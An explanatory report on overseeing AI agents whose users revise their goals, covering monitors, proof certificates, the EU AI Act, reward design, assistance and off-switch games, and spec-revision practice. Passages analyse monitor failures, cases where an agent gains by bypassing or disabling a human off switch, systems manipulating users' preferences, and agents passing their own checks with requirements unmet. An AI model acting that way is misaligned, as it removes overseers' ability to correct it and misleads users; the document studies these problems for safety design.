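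Dalrymple and colleagues argue that once people have settled on good specifications and built efficient tools, verifying each new system with these methods could take much less work. This is convincing for requirements that seldom change, such as a machine refusing every login without the right credentials or a DNA synthesiser being unable to make certain pathogens. It is less convincing for a task that someone revises several times in an afternoon. The tools and much of the world model would carry over, but some of the proof would need redoing each time. Better automatic provers would reduce that work, but they would not detect an out-of-date specification.

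Their proposal does include a natural point for review. An operator could deploy a system for a limited period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But redoing the proof with the old specification would only repeat the mistake, so somebody must also check whether the specification is still right. They suggest that AI systems could help by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

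Work on tools for such proofs already allows for change. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its researchers are designing languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates that people can keep under version control, which stores every revision. A certificate could then name the version of the specification it covers, and an overseer could check whether that version is still current.

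### Legal duties tied to an intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act also relies on a goal that someone declares in advance. In the text adopted in 2024, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is broadly the organisation that supplies the system under its own name, whether it developed the system itself or had it developed. The purpose helps determine whether the system is high-risk, and if it is, the provider must assess it against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market.

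Most revisions don't affect a system's intended purpose. A drawing program has the same purpose whether or not its connectors reroute. For larger changes, the Act has a rule on substantial modification. It covers changes made after a system is on the market or in use that were not planned for in the first assessment, and that either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A high-risk system changed in this way needs a new assessment. An organisation that substantially modifies somebody else's system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, takes on the provider's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The law therefore has an explicit way to revise the goal, but it works only if someone recognises the change.

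A company might use a general office agent to put job applications into a standard format. If a manager then types "now rank the applicants and reject the bottom half", the agent would treat this as an ordinary addition to its task. Legally, however, the company may have begun using the agent for recruitment, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, and may have taken on a provider's duties. Lawyers could dispute whether one instruction changes a system's purpose. But a monitor with the current specification would flag nothing, because the agent did exactly what the manager asked. The failure might be discovered only when a regulator asked for an assessment that nobody had made.

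The rule may also discourage good changes. The cost of a new assessment gives providers a reason to delay improvements, or to describe the original purpose so broadly that few changes count as modifications. A broad description also gives an overseer less to check. The Act eases the problem for systems that keep learning after release, because changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

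These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amending law postponed them, and EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists that law as signed on 8 July 2026 and in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Many systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives their providers another reason not to change them.

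### Where a fixed reference works best

A fixed reference still has advantages. It is simple, because the overseer needs only one text and doesn't have to decide which later messages count. It is also easy to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that regulators and the public can examine and challenge an explicit specification, and that parties who do not trust one another can check a proof against it. Both would be much harder if the specification changed every week.

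A text that nobody can change during a session also guards against two ways of shifting the goal. If an agent could rewrite the goal or offer its own account of what the user now wants, it could excuse almost anything. An intruder who managed to pose as the user could do the same with one message. Anthropic's classifier guards against the first problem by excluding the agent's explanations and considering only the user's words and the agent's actions.

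The argument is strongest for prohibitions, because people seldom have a good reason to reverse them mid-task. Suppose that, instead of 80 of the 1,000 sessions having a changed goal, only one has a legitimate reason to break a rule. With the other assumptions unchanged, the monitor that has only the original text raises about 30 alarms, 30% of them real. It does almost as well as the monitor with the current specification.

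Claude Code has prohibitions of this kind, which Anthropic calls "hard denies". They cover actions such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service, and organisations can add their own. The automatic check is designed never to approve these actions, even if the user asks for them. To take one anyway, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

A fixed reference also suits short tasks. If each message has a 5% chance of revising the plan, the plan has a 90% chance of staying unchanged through two more messages, but only a 54% chance through 12. Some long-running systems can combine a small fixed core with a larger set of changeable requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues' example is a self-driving car with a full set of rules for known conditions and a smaller set of essential safety rules for everything else.

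The argument is weakest for long tasks in which people learn what they want by looking at results. A tamper-proof reference gives little protection if 91% of its alarms are false, because reviewers may stop paying attention.

### Testing the overseer

An organisation can find out which goal its monitor really uses by replaying one task in three ways. In the drawing program, the starting point would be a menu with working rerouting.

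| What happens | Correct response | Monitor that uses only the first request | Monitor that accepts whatever the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user withdraws rerouting and the agent removes it | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| The user withdraws rerouting and the agent keeps it | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| The user says nothing and the agent removes rerouting | Flag | Flag | Pass |

All three replays are necessary. A monitor that never flags anything would pass a test that used only the obedient agent, and a test that used only the unrequested change would not reveal the fixed goal. The tester should repeat the set with different tasks and with revisions phrased both as complaints and as polite next steps. Even if the monitor passes 30 obedient agents in a row, its true rate of false alarms on such revisions could be almost 10%.

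The same reversal can test the other kinds of oversight. With plan approval, the tester checks whether the affected steps lose their approved status and the agent asks again before continuing. With a proof, the tester changes the specification and checks whether anyone withdraws or relabels the old certificate. For legal duties, the tester needs a different message, such as the request to rank job applicants, and checks whether it reaches the person responsible for compliance before the agent acts on it.

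## Training methods and theories that treat the goal as constant

Plans, monitors and proofs compare an agent's work with a goal from outside the agent. Training can also build a goal into the agent before any overseer looks at it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and gradually learns to act in ways that raise its total. The reward function is the rule that produces these scores, and it is a specification written in numbers. For the drawing menu, a developer might award five points for creating the right shape and three for attaching the connector, and deduct four for every older test that breaks.

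A reward function can't leave a question open the way a written request can. Dragging is not on the developer's list, so it has a weight of zero, and a connector that stays behind scores the same as one that reroutes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls the written reward function a proxy reward, as distinct from the true reward, which expresses what the designer prefers and is too complex to write down exactly.

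Three formal proposals are meant to stop agents from taking the proxy literally. In each, the agent is unsure about the true reward, but that reward stays the same.

| Proposal | What the agent is unsure about | What it learns from | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The reward the designer intended | The written reward and the setting it was written for | The intended reward |
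| Assistance game | A reward that only the human knows | The human's actions | That reward, and the human's knowledge of it |
| Off-switch game | The value of one proposed action | Whether the human allows it | That value |

### Reading a written reward as evidence

People write a reward with particular situations in mind. In the main example in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects no other kind of ground. The robot later comes to lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives into it.

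With inverse reward design, the robot works out which intended rewards could have led Alice to write this one. It assumes that she chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the setting she was thinking of. Let *w* be a candidate for the weights she intended, *w̃* the weights she wrote and *M̃* the setting. Then:

P(*w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ̃*) ÷ *Z*(*w*)

P(*w*) is how likely the candidate seemed beforehand. *φ̃* counts what a robot following the written reward would typically do in that setting, such as how many squares of each kind it would cross, so *w*·*φ̃* is the candidate's score for this behaviour. A larger *β* means more trust in Alice's skill at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just because it scores all behaviour highly.

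Suppose the robot would cross eight squares of dirt, two of grass and none of lava. The score is then 8*w*(dirt) + 2*w*(grass) + 0*w*(lava), so the weight on lava doesn't affect it. That weight doesn't affect *Z*(*w*) either, because there is no lava for any reward to send the robot across. The robot is therefore exactly as unsure about lava after reading Alice's reward as it was before.

The robot must also plan cautiously. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10 or +10, it averages zero, and a robot that maximises the average reward will drive straight through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the route that did best under the worst plausible weights. In simulated grids where 5% of the test squares were lava, this robot avoided lava better than one that took the reward literally. It did less well when Alice's reward scored a classifier's labels instead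 of the raw observations, because the robot then found it harder to infer which rewards she might have intended.

The same reasoning applies to the drawing menu. The user was thinking about creating shapes, and both kinds of connector look the same until a shape moves. An agent that reasoned this way would realise that the request doesn't specify what should happen during dragging. It could then ask the user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also recommend asking, because a robot that always plans for the worst also avoids unexpected good outcomes. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the intended one, and its simple model of Alice's mistakes leaves out systematic ones.

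### Learning a reward that only the human knows

In an assistance game, a human and a robot act together and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the part of the reward the robot doesn't know, θ, as a set of "static reward parameters". Both gain when the robot understands θ, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

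In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more than paperclips.

| What the human makes | Value | What the robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
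| Two staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| One of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, gives the two totals in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). The human teaches the robot something worth more than four dollars by giving up two cents.

What the robot learned is worth that much only if it stays true. Suppose the human's θ rises to 0.8 before the robot's turn. Making 50 of each still yields $50, but making 90 paperclips would now yield $72. The robot has no reason to check for a change, because the model holds θ constant. The model also assumes that the human knows θ from the start, which excludes users who must see their options before they know what they want.

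Later work has mostly made these games larger or easier to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier experiments. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for repeated games that approach a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best result. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the game exactly for problems where one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, but one step can't resolve it permanently if the person may later change their mind.

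### When an agent gains by letting a person stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot's deference to a human as a single decision. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth zero. The robot is designed to do what is best for the human, but it isn't given the value of *U*.

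If the human knows *U* and chooses well, the action goes ahead only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average. Without the human, the robot can do no better than max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is never worse:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Because max(*U*, 0) is never less than zero or *U*, its average is never less than zero or the average of *U*.

Suppose a coding agent wants to replace all the connector code in the drawing program. There is a 70% chance that this saves the user 40 minutes and a 30% chance that it wastes 60. If the agent acts immediately, the expected saving is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 minutes. If it waits for the user to review the change, the expected saving is 0.7 × 40 = 28 minutes, because the user blocks the change if it is bad. Waiting therefore saves the user 18 more minutes on average. If the agent were certain that the change was good, waiting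 would gain nothing.

A user who makes mistakes reduces this gain. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the change is good or bad, waiting is worth 28 − 46*e* minutes, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 39%. If the agent is 95% sure that the change is good, acting is worth 35 minutes and waiting 38 − 41*e*, so the agent should wait only if *e* is below about 7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler has poor judgement, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be a bad idea.

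In their own model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* at 20 minutes, our user would allow the good change 88% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time, and waiting would be worth about 24 minutes. Habitual approval is more damaging. A user who allowed every good change but, like Anthropic's testers, stopped only 13.6% of bad ones would cut the gain from 18 minutes to 2.4.

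The basic result has held up under less idealized assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) derives the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model several kinds of limited human reasoning and find that an agent must still be uncertain about the human's utility to leave the switch alone.

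A difference in knowledge between the user and the agent weakens the result more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version the code is compatible with. The four combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
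|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. They do better if the agent runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even when the agent shares the user's aims and the user is perfectly rational, the agent may do best to bypass the switch sometimes. Giving the user more information doesn't always help, because in some cases it leads the agent to defer less. Coding tasks often have this structure, since the user knows what they want and the agent knows the code.

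### When the person finds out later, or changes

People often can't judge an action until they see its result, and in such cases the off switch matters most after the agent has finished. If our user has no idea whether the new connector code will suit them, they will approve it with some probability *p* that does not depend on *U*. Waiting is then worth only 10*p* minutes, which is never more than acting at once. The user can judge the code only after dragging a few shapes. If undoing a bad change at that point takes 15 minutes in total, acting and then letting the user decide is worth 28 − 0.3 × 15 = 23.5 minutes.

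Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the game, which is that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what *U* is and then decide for itself.

A change in *U* causes a different problem. An agent that has seen a user approve rerouting many times may estimate only a 0.1% chance that the user doesn't want it. If a mistake wastes 60 minutes, asking saves 0.06 minutes on average, so the agent stops asking. But if there is a 5% chance that the user has changed their mind since the last approval, asking would save three minutes. An agent that treats *U* as constant has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain, and the passage of time never gives it more. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) partly avoids this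 by treating the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. That protects the user's ability to stop the agent, but it doesn't tell the agent what the user now wants.

### Rewards that change and that the agent can influence

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of a constant reward. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to the usual description of a situation. This state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

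In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob scores each step without them at +10 and each step with them at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then scores a step without them at −100 and a step with them at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views. The total over ten steps depends on whether it is calculated from Bob's original scores or his scores as a believer.

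| What the system does | Scored by the original Bob | Scored by the believer | Scored by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows them | +100 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Always shows them | −1,000 | +1,000 | +800 |

The last column is close to how recommendation systems learn from clicks. A system that maximises that column will convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. Converting him scores 0 over two steps and 100 over three, while leaving him alone scores 20 over two steps and 30 over three.

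Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise.

| Definition | Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep a believer a believer | Locks in the first view |
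| Natural shifts | The person's, as it would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't aim for anything better, and may still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how it develops | Leaves him alone | Forbids good influence too |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Depends on his current view | Gives up planning, and still allows clickbait |
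| Privileged | That of one version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose correctly |
| ParetoUD | Every version's, and none may do worse than with no system | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Relying on the person's first view can still lead to bad influence. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial view pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would later rate each step at −10.

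Forbidding influence can also block influence that people would later welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe a digital personal trainer whose client, Diana, is tired and doesn't want to be nudged to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, so any definition that uses only the numbers must treat the two alike. If it protects Bob from influence, it also stops the system from nudging Diana. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, which requires someone to decide which influence is legitimate.

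These examples show that each definition can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers and judged which outcomes were bad. Adding up Bob's scores over time also assumes that his two selves use the same scale, which philosophers dispute. In a coding task, the agent usually has much less to gain from changing the user. But an agent that can't get rerouting to work could persuade the user that fixed connectors look cleaner, and the final-reward definition would count that as success. Carroll and colleagues consider this definition similar to the standard way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare finished answers.

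Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model. They argue that influence is unavoidable, so designers should govern it, and they object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Their sketch separates a person's beliefs from their preferences and splits the preferences into layers, from passing wants to lasting values. It limits how much conflict a system may create between those layers. Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not end up strongly preferring that events had gone differently.

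On its own, that last test has the same flaw as final reward, because the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with safeguards against manipulation and false beliefs. They propose a framework but report no experiments, and somebody must still choose values for its tolerances. The framework also treats one quantity as constant, a "true experienced well-being" that the system estimates over the person's whole history.

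### The case for a deeper goal that never changed

Someone who treats the goal as constant can accept that requests change but argue that the underlying wish stays the same. Our user wanted readable diagrams quickly. They asked for rerouting because they expected it to help, then found that the jumping lines made the diagrams harder to read. This changed their belief about rerouting but not their wish for readable diagrams. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call such a change in belief a change in reward.

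*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) formalizes this idea. A designer writes a separate reward for each of several settings, and the robot treats them all as evidence of one true reward. The method assumes that the designer's errors are independent given the true reward, so the robot can multiply the evidence from each reward, and the order in which the rewards arrived doesn't matter.

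That independence causes trouble when someone reverses a request. Suppose a user asks for rerouting in ten messages, then asks for fixed connectors in an eleventh. If the agent considers each message 90% reliable, each one multiplies the odds of the option it requests by nine, so the agent still favours rerouting by 9⁹, or about 387 million, to one. An agent that allows a 10% chance of a change of mind between messages would put fixed connectors at 53%, and would have good reason to ask which one the user wants.

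The defender can rightly reply that the ten messages were not independent, because the user wrote them all before trying the feature and any mistaken expectation would affect every one. Suppose the first ten messages together make it 70% likely that rerouting serves the user's deeper goal, and that a message sent after trying it is 95% reliable. The chance that fixed connectors are right is then 0.3 × 0.95 ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05), or 89%. An agent can therefore assume that the deeper goal is constant and still follow the latest message, as long as it considers what the user had seen when writing each one.

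The defence works best for clarifications, where by definition the person already wanted the detail. It works less consistently for additions. Blur effects may serve the same wish for readable diagrams, but if a manager now wants the diagrams to match the company's colours, the defender has to appeal to a broader wish, such as satisfying whoever uses them. Some reversals also fit, including the one caused by jumping lines. Others are harder to fit. For example, a user may come to like the look of fixed connectors after working with them for a week, without learning anything new about them.

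The defender can always save the theory by making the goal broad enough. Carroll and colleagues prove that, once somebody has chosen how to score whole histories, any problem with changing rewards can be rewritten as one with a constant reward. The rewritten problem counts everything that has happened so far as part of the current situation. A goal such as "whatever this person wants at the time" is constant too, but it is too broad to guide what an agent builds or to give an overseer anything to check. The defence is useful only when the deeper goal is specific enough to rule out some future requests.

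Even if the defence succeeds, fixed-goal oversight still fails. The wish for readable diagrams may never have changed, but the line in the specification that requires rerouting is still wrong, and so is any monitor or approval that relies on it.

### Evidence that could separate learning from change

People would probably say they were happy with the new version in either case, so asking them afterwards provides little evidence.

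The simplest way to test whether the user's goal changed is to remove the reason they gave for the reversal. If they gave up rerouting because the lines jumped, a developer can make the lines move smoothly and offer rerouting again. If the user accepts, they probably wanted the same thing all along. If they still refuse, either their goal has changed or the reason they gave was incomplete.

A company could get stronger evidence by comparing users. It could show half of its new users both kinds of connector before they write a request, and let the other half begin as usual. If reversals come from learning, the first group should choose fixed connectors at the start about as often as the second group ends up choosing them. The company could also vary which kind the agent recommends, while giving everyone the same facts. If users' final choices follow the recommendation, the agent is influencing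 them beyond the facts it provides.

An analyst could test the learning account without an experiment by looking at when people reverse a requirement. If the account is right, reversals should cluster soon after the first trial and then become rare, because people have less left to find out. If people's wishes drift instead, reversals should continue for as long as they use the feature. Only a few per cent of recorded sessions involve a changed goal, so the analyst would need thousands of sessions and would have to follow the same projects for weeks.

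All of these tests are imperfect, because a demonstration can change the wish it is meant to reveal. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their first preference was weak, and other research in which the wording of a question changed the answer. If users who saw both connectors choose differently from those who didn't, the demonstration may have informed them, changed what they wanted, or both. Removing the reason for a reversal is less open to this problem, because the user has already tried the feature and the only change is that the lines no longer jump.

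## Building revision into oversight

An overseer seldom needs to settle whether a user learned something or changed their mind, because the specification has to change either way. The practical problem is to let the right people change it openly, and to make sure that every later check uses the new text. A procedure for this has six steps:

1. Separate the prohibitions, which nobody may change during the task, from the goals, which people may change.
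2. Keep the current specification in one place, with a number for each version and each requirement.
3. Name the people who may revise it.
4. Record every proposed revision, accepted or refused, with its reason.
5. Judge the agent against the current version.
6. Require fresh approval when a revision widens the agent's access or makes a mistake more costly.

Engineers, toolmakers and AI companies already practise each step somewhere. The evidence is uneven, and it covers single steps rather than the whole procedure.

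### Fixing the prohibitions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. The root rules at the top are mostly prohibitions, and neither developers nor users can override them. Lower levels include defaults that people can change by asking. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. That works for prohibitions, since an agent that does nothing rarely breaks one, but it would not help an agent achieve a goal.

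Spec Kit, GitHub's free toolkit for writing specifications for coding agents, similarly divides requirements between files. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* describes a "constitution" file for a project's non-negotiable requirements and another file that defines a single feature. The sample constitution in GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* requires a rollback plan for every change to the database's structure. GitHub advises teams to include only principles they already follow or have explicitly agreed to adopt, because unrealistic rules create noise.

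The overseer can decide whether a rule belongs among the prohibitions by asking if anyone might have a good reason to lift it before the task ends. "Never send customers' drawings outside the company" probably belongs there, but "Connectors must reroute" does not. If the list is too long, people will have to break some of its rules to get their work done and will get used to working around it.

The prohibitions can still change between tasks. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final updates. Each model is supposed to follow only the version OpenAI trained it on.

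### Keeping one current version

Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, keeps a feature's requirements, design and task list in three files. Kiro's *Best practices* recommends changing the requirements first, then having the agent update the design to match, then synchronising the task list, which creates tasks for the new requirements. Teams store the files with the code under version control, which preserves older versions. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* adds that Kiro's tasks trace back to numbered requirements, so someone who withdraws requirement 3 can find the tasks that served it. *Best practices* explains how to add tasks but not how to undo unwanted work, so after a reversal someone still has to look for what it affects.

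For bug fixes, Kiro also has the user write down what must not change, in the form "when this happens, the system shall continue to do that", and generates tests for both the fix and the preserved behaviour. The same form suits a reversal. For example, a user who withdraws rerouting could add that when someone converts a shape, the program shall continue to keep the shape's text and style.

GitHub describes three ways to treat a feature's specification after the work is finished. A team can leave it unchanged as a historical record, maintain it as a "living contract" from which it regenerates the plans and tasks, or update it with discoveries made in the code. An overseer needs the living contract, and version control also preserves the historical record. Updating the specification from the code is riskier when an agent writes the code, because a mistake could become a requirement. Discoveries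 should enter the specification only after a person accepts them.

These guides describe practice and report no measurements. The closest evidence is from *SWE-Shift*, which found a benefit from deleting old conversation. That supports giving the agent one current text rather than a long history to interpret.

### Naming who may revise, and recording why

Large engineering projects often have a change control board, a small group that approves, refuses or defers each proposed change to the agreed requirements. Its members usually represent the customer, the developers and the testers. Jones compared large software projects and found that poor change control was common among the failures. This gives the practice some support, although badly run projects tend to have many faults at once. A board that meets every week is too slow for an agent that finishes in an afternoon. For most tasks, one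 named owner is enough to decide on changes, with a second person for changes to the agent's access.

Under the *Model Spec*, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level if it contradicts or overrides the earlier one or makes it irrelevant. If the model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. The model's own messages have no authority, and web pages, tool results and quoted text have none unless someone with authority has delegated it to them.

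The entry for a revision should include the user's words, the result they objected to, the one they later accepted, and the numbers of the requirements that the revision adds, changes or withdraws. The user's words alone may not show what they wanted. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 corrective or clarifying messages from SWE-chat and found that 135 (41%) pointed out a problem without stating what the user wanted instead.

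A record of a correction also needs to include the user's reason for it. LiveAsset, a system that learns from corrections, stores each requirement with an explanation of why the user wanted it. In one example, an agent writes a review of a hair styler, and the user objects to an invented claim about how much time it saves. The stored requirement is to insert a placeholder when the time is unknown. The explanation is that personal claims should reflect actual experience, which shows when the requirement applies. When Liu and colleagues removed the explanations but kept the requirements, the share of requirements that agents satisfied fell by 3.4 to 13.7 percentage points across three benchmarks and two models. The corrections came from simulated users, so the effect may differ with real people.

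Recording the reason for a revision also makes it clear when the revision should be reconsidered. For example, the owner may want to restore rerouting if the lines no longer jump about.

The record should also include the agent's choices. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) proposes turning decisions that nobody specified, such as what a function returns when an item is missing, into small checks that run the program on a case that reveals the choice. Rules learned from corrections exist only after an agent has built something wrong, but a list of the agent's choices lets the owner object sooner.

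### Judging the agent against the current version

Agents often ignore a revision even when they have it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took 19 tasks from one user's history with coding agents, removed the preferences that the user had had to enforce by correcting the agent, and tested whether six models followed them.

| How the agent received the user's past corrections | Preferences followed |
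|---|---|
| Not at all | 31.6% |
| From a memory system that retrieved related records | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Choosing the relevant rules made no real difference by itself, while adding conditions and checks raised the rate by about 16 points. The test had only 29 preference checks, all from the same person, but larger experiments with simulated users had results in the same direction. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference in 34.7% of rounds with TellOnce and 73.6% with the best competing method, while its task scores stayed about the same.

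TellOnce turns a correction into a rule with a stated scope, and removes a rule only when the user explicitly retracts it. Before it activates an automatic check, it writes examples that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate model call labels these examples without access to the intended answers, and TellOnce activates the check only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the right result on every example. If the evidence is insufficient, the check returns "unknown", which does not count as a pass. An overseer could also test checks before using them and refuse to count "unknown" as a pass. Zhou and colleagues tested rule updates mainly in isolated components, not with users who kept changing their preferences, so their results support the method better for lasting preferences than for repeated reversals.

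An agent can also pass its automatic checks while a requirement remains unmet. Liu and colleagues compared their system, LiveAsset, with TellOnce on 20 research and reporting tasks. Each system released 78 runs, and 35 of TellOnce's and 10 of LiveAsset's had passed the system's checks with at least one requirement unmet. LiveAsset repeats every relevant check after each new output, even those already passed, because a later edit can undo earlier work. A person should still inspect some of the runs that pass.

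An agent should work from a short, current specification and be able to look up the full record behind it. On one benchmark of changed tasks, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 0.957 with the complete history of earlier interactions and 0.866 with LiveAsset's distilled version of that history.

The overseer should record which version of the specification each verdict applies to. When version 4 replaces version 3, the overseer can then list the passing verdicts from version 3 and repeat the checks that the revision affects. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a record format that identifies the version of the policy behind a decision, and forbids any lasting change without such a record.

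### Approving again when the stakes rise

The *Model Spec* requires an agent to work within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope covers which subgoals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. It may come from the design of a product or from a short negotiation. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours and asks for corrections.

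OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a fixed format, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. Only the original user or developer can approve a change, even if an action outside the scope seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope has a timer, and when it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the agent delegates work, the other agents must follow the same scope and respect later changes, including an order to stop. Requiring them to respect later changes helps prevent a second agent and its monitor from continuing with an outdated request.

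These are intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet them. The case for an explicit scope rests mostly on the failures that occur without one. When Anthropic's classifier missed dangerous actions, it had often mistaken something earlier in the conversation for consent, and a list of permitted tools makes that mistake less likely.

Fresh approval should be rare enough for people to read what they approve. OpenAI warns that if an agent's scope is so narrow that trivial actions need confirmation, users could learn to confirm everything. Kiro lets users skip the reviews between stages for prototypes and familiar features, but recommends keeping them for unfamiliar work and fields with strict compliance rules. A change to a button's colour therefore needs only an entry in the record. Fresh approval should be required if a revision gives the agent new data, tools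 or money, affects more people, or permits an irreversible action. The agent should then present a short revised plan, since users often redirect agents at the planning stage.

### How often to check in

A user who sends a revision unprompted interrupts the agent's work at once. Other revisions wait until the user looks at the work, and in the meantime the agent builds on a choice that the user will reject. Suppose that the agent makes *r* such choices per hour, that a check takes *c* hours, and that the user checks every *T* hours. Checking then costs *c*/*T* per hour of work. A bad choice falls on average halfway between two checks, so each one wastes *T*/2 hours, and together they waste *rT*/2 per hour:

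loss per hour = *c*/*T* + *rT*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The loss is smallest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *r*/2, is zero, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c*/*r*)

If a check takes six minutes (*c* = 0.1) and the agent makes one such choice every ten hours (*r* = 0.1), the best interval is about 1.4 hours. The loss is then about 8.5 minutes per hour, half of it in checks and half in wasted work. The interval doesn't have to be exact, because checking twice or half as often raises the loss by only a quarter. Checking once in an eight-hour day would raise the loss to 25 minutes per hour.

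An organisation can estimate *r* by dividing the number of revisions its check-ins produced by the hours its agents worked. Four revisions in 40 hours give an estimate of 0.1 per hour. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.26 per hour, and the best interval between check-ins anywhere from 2.7 hours down to 0.9.

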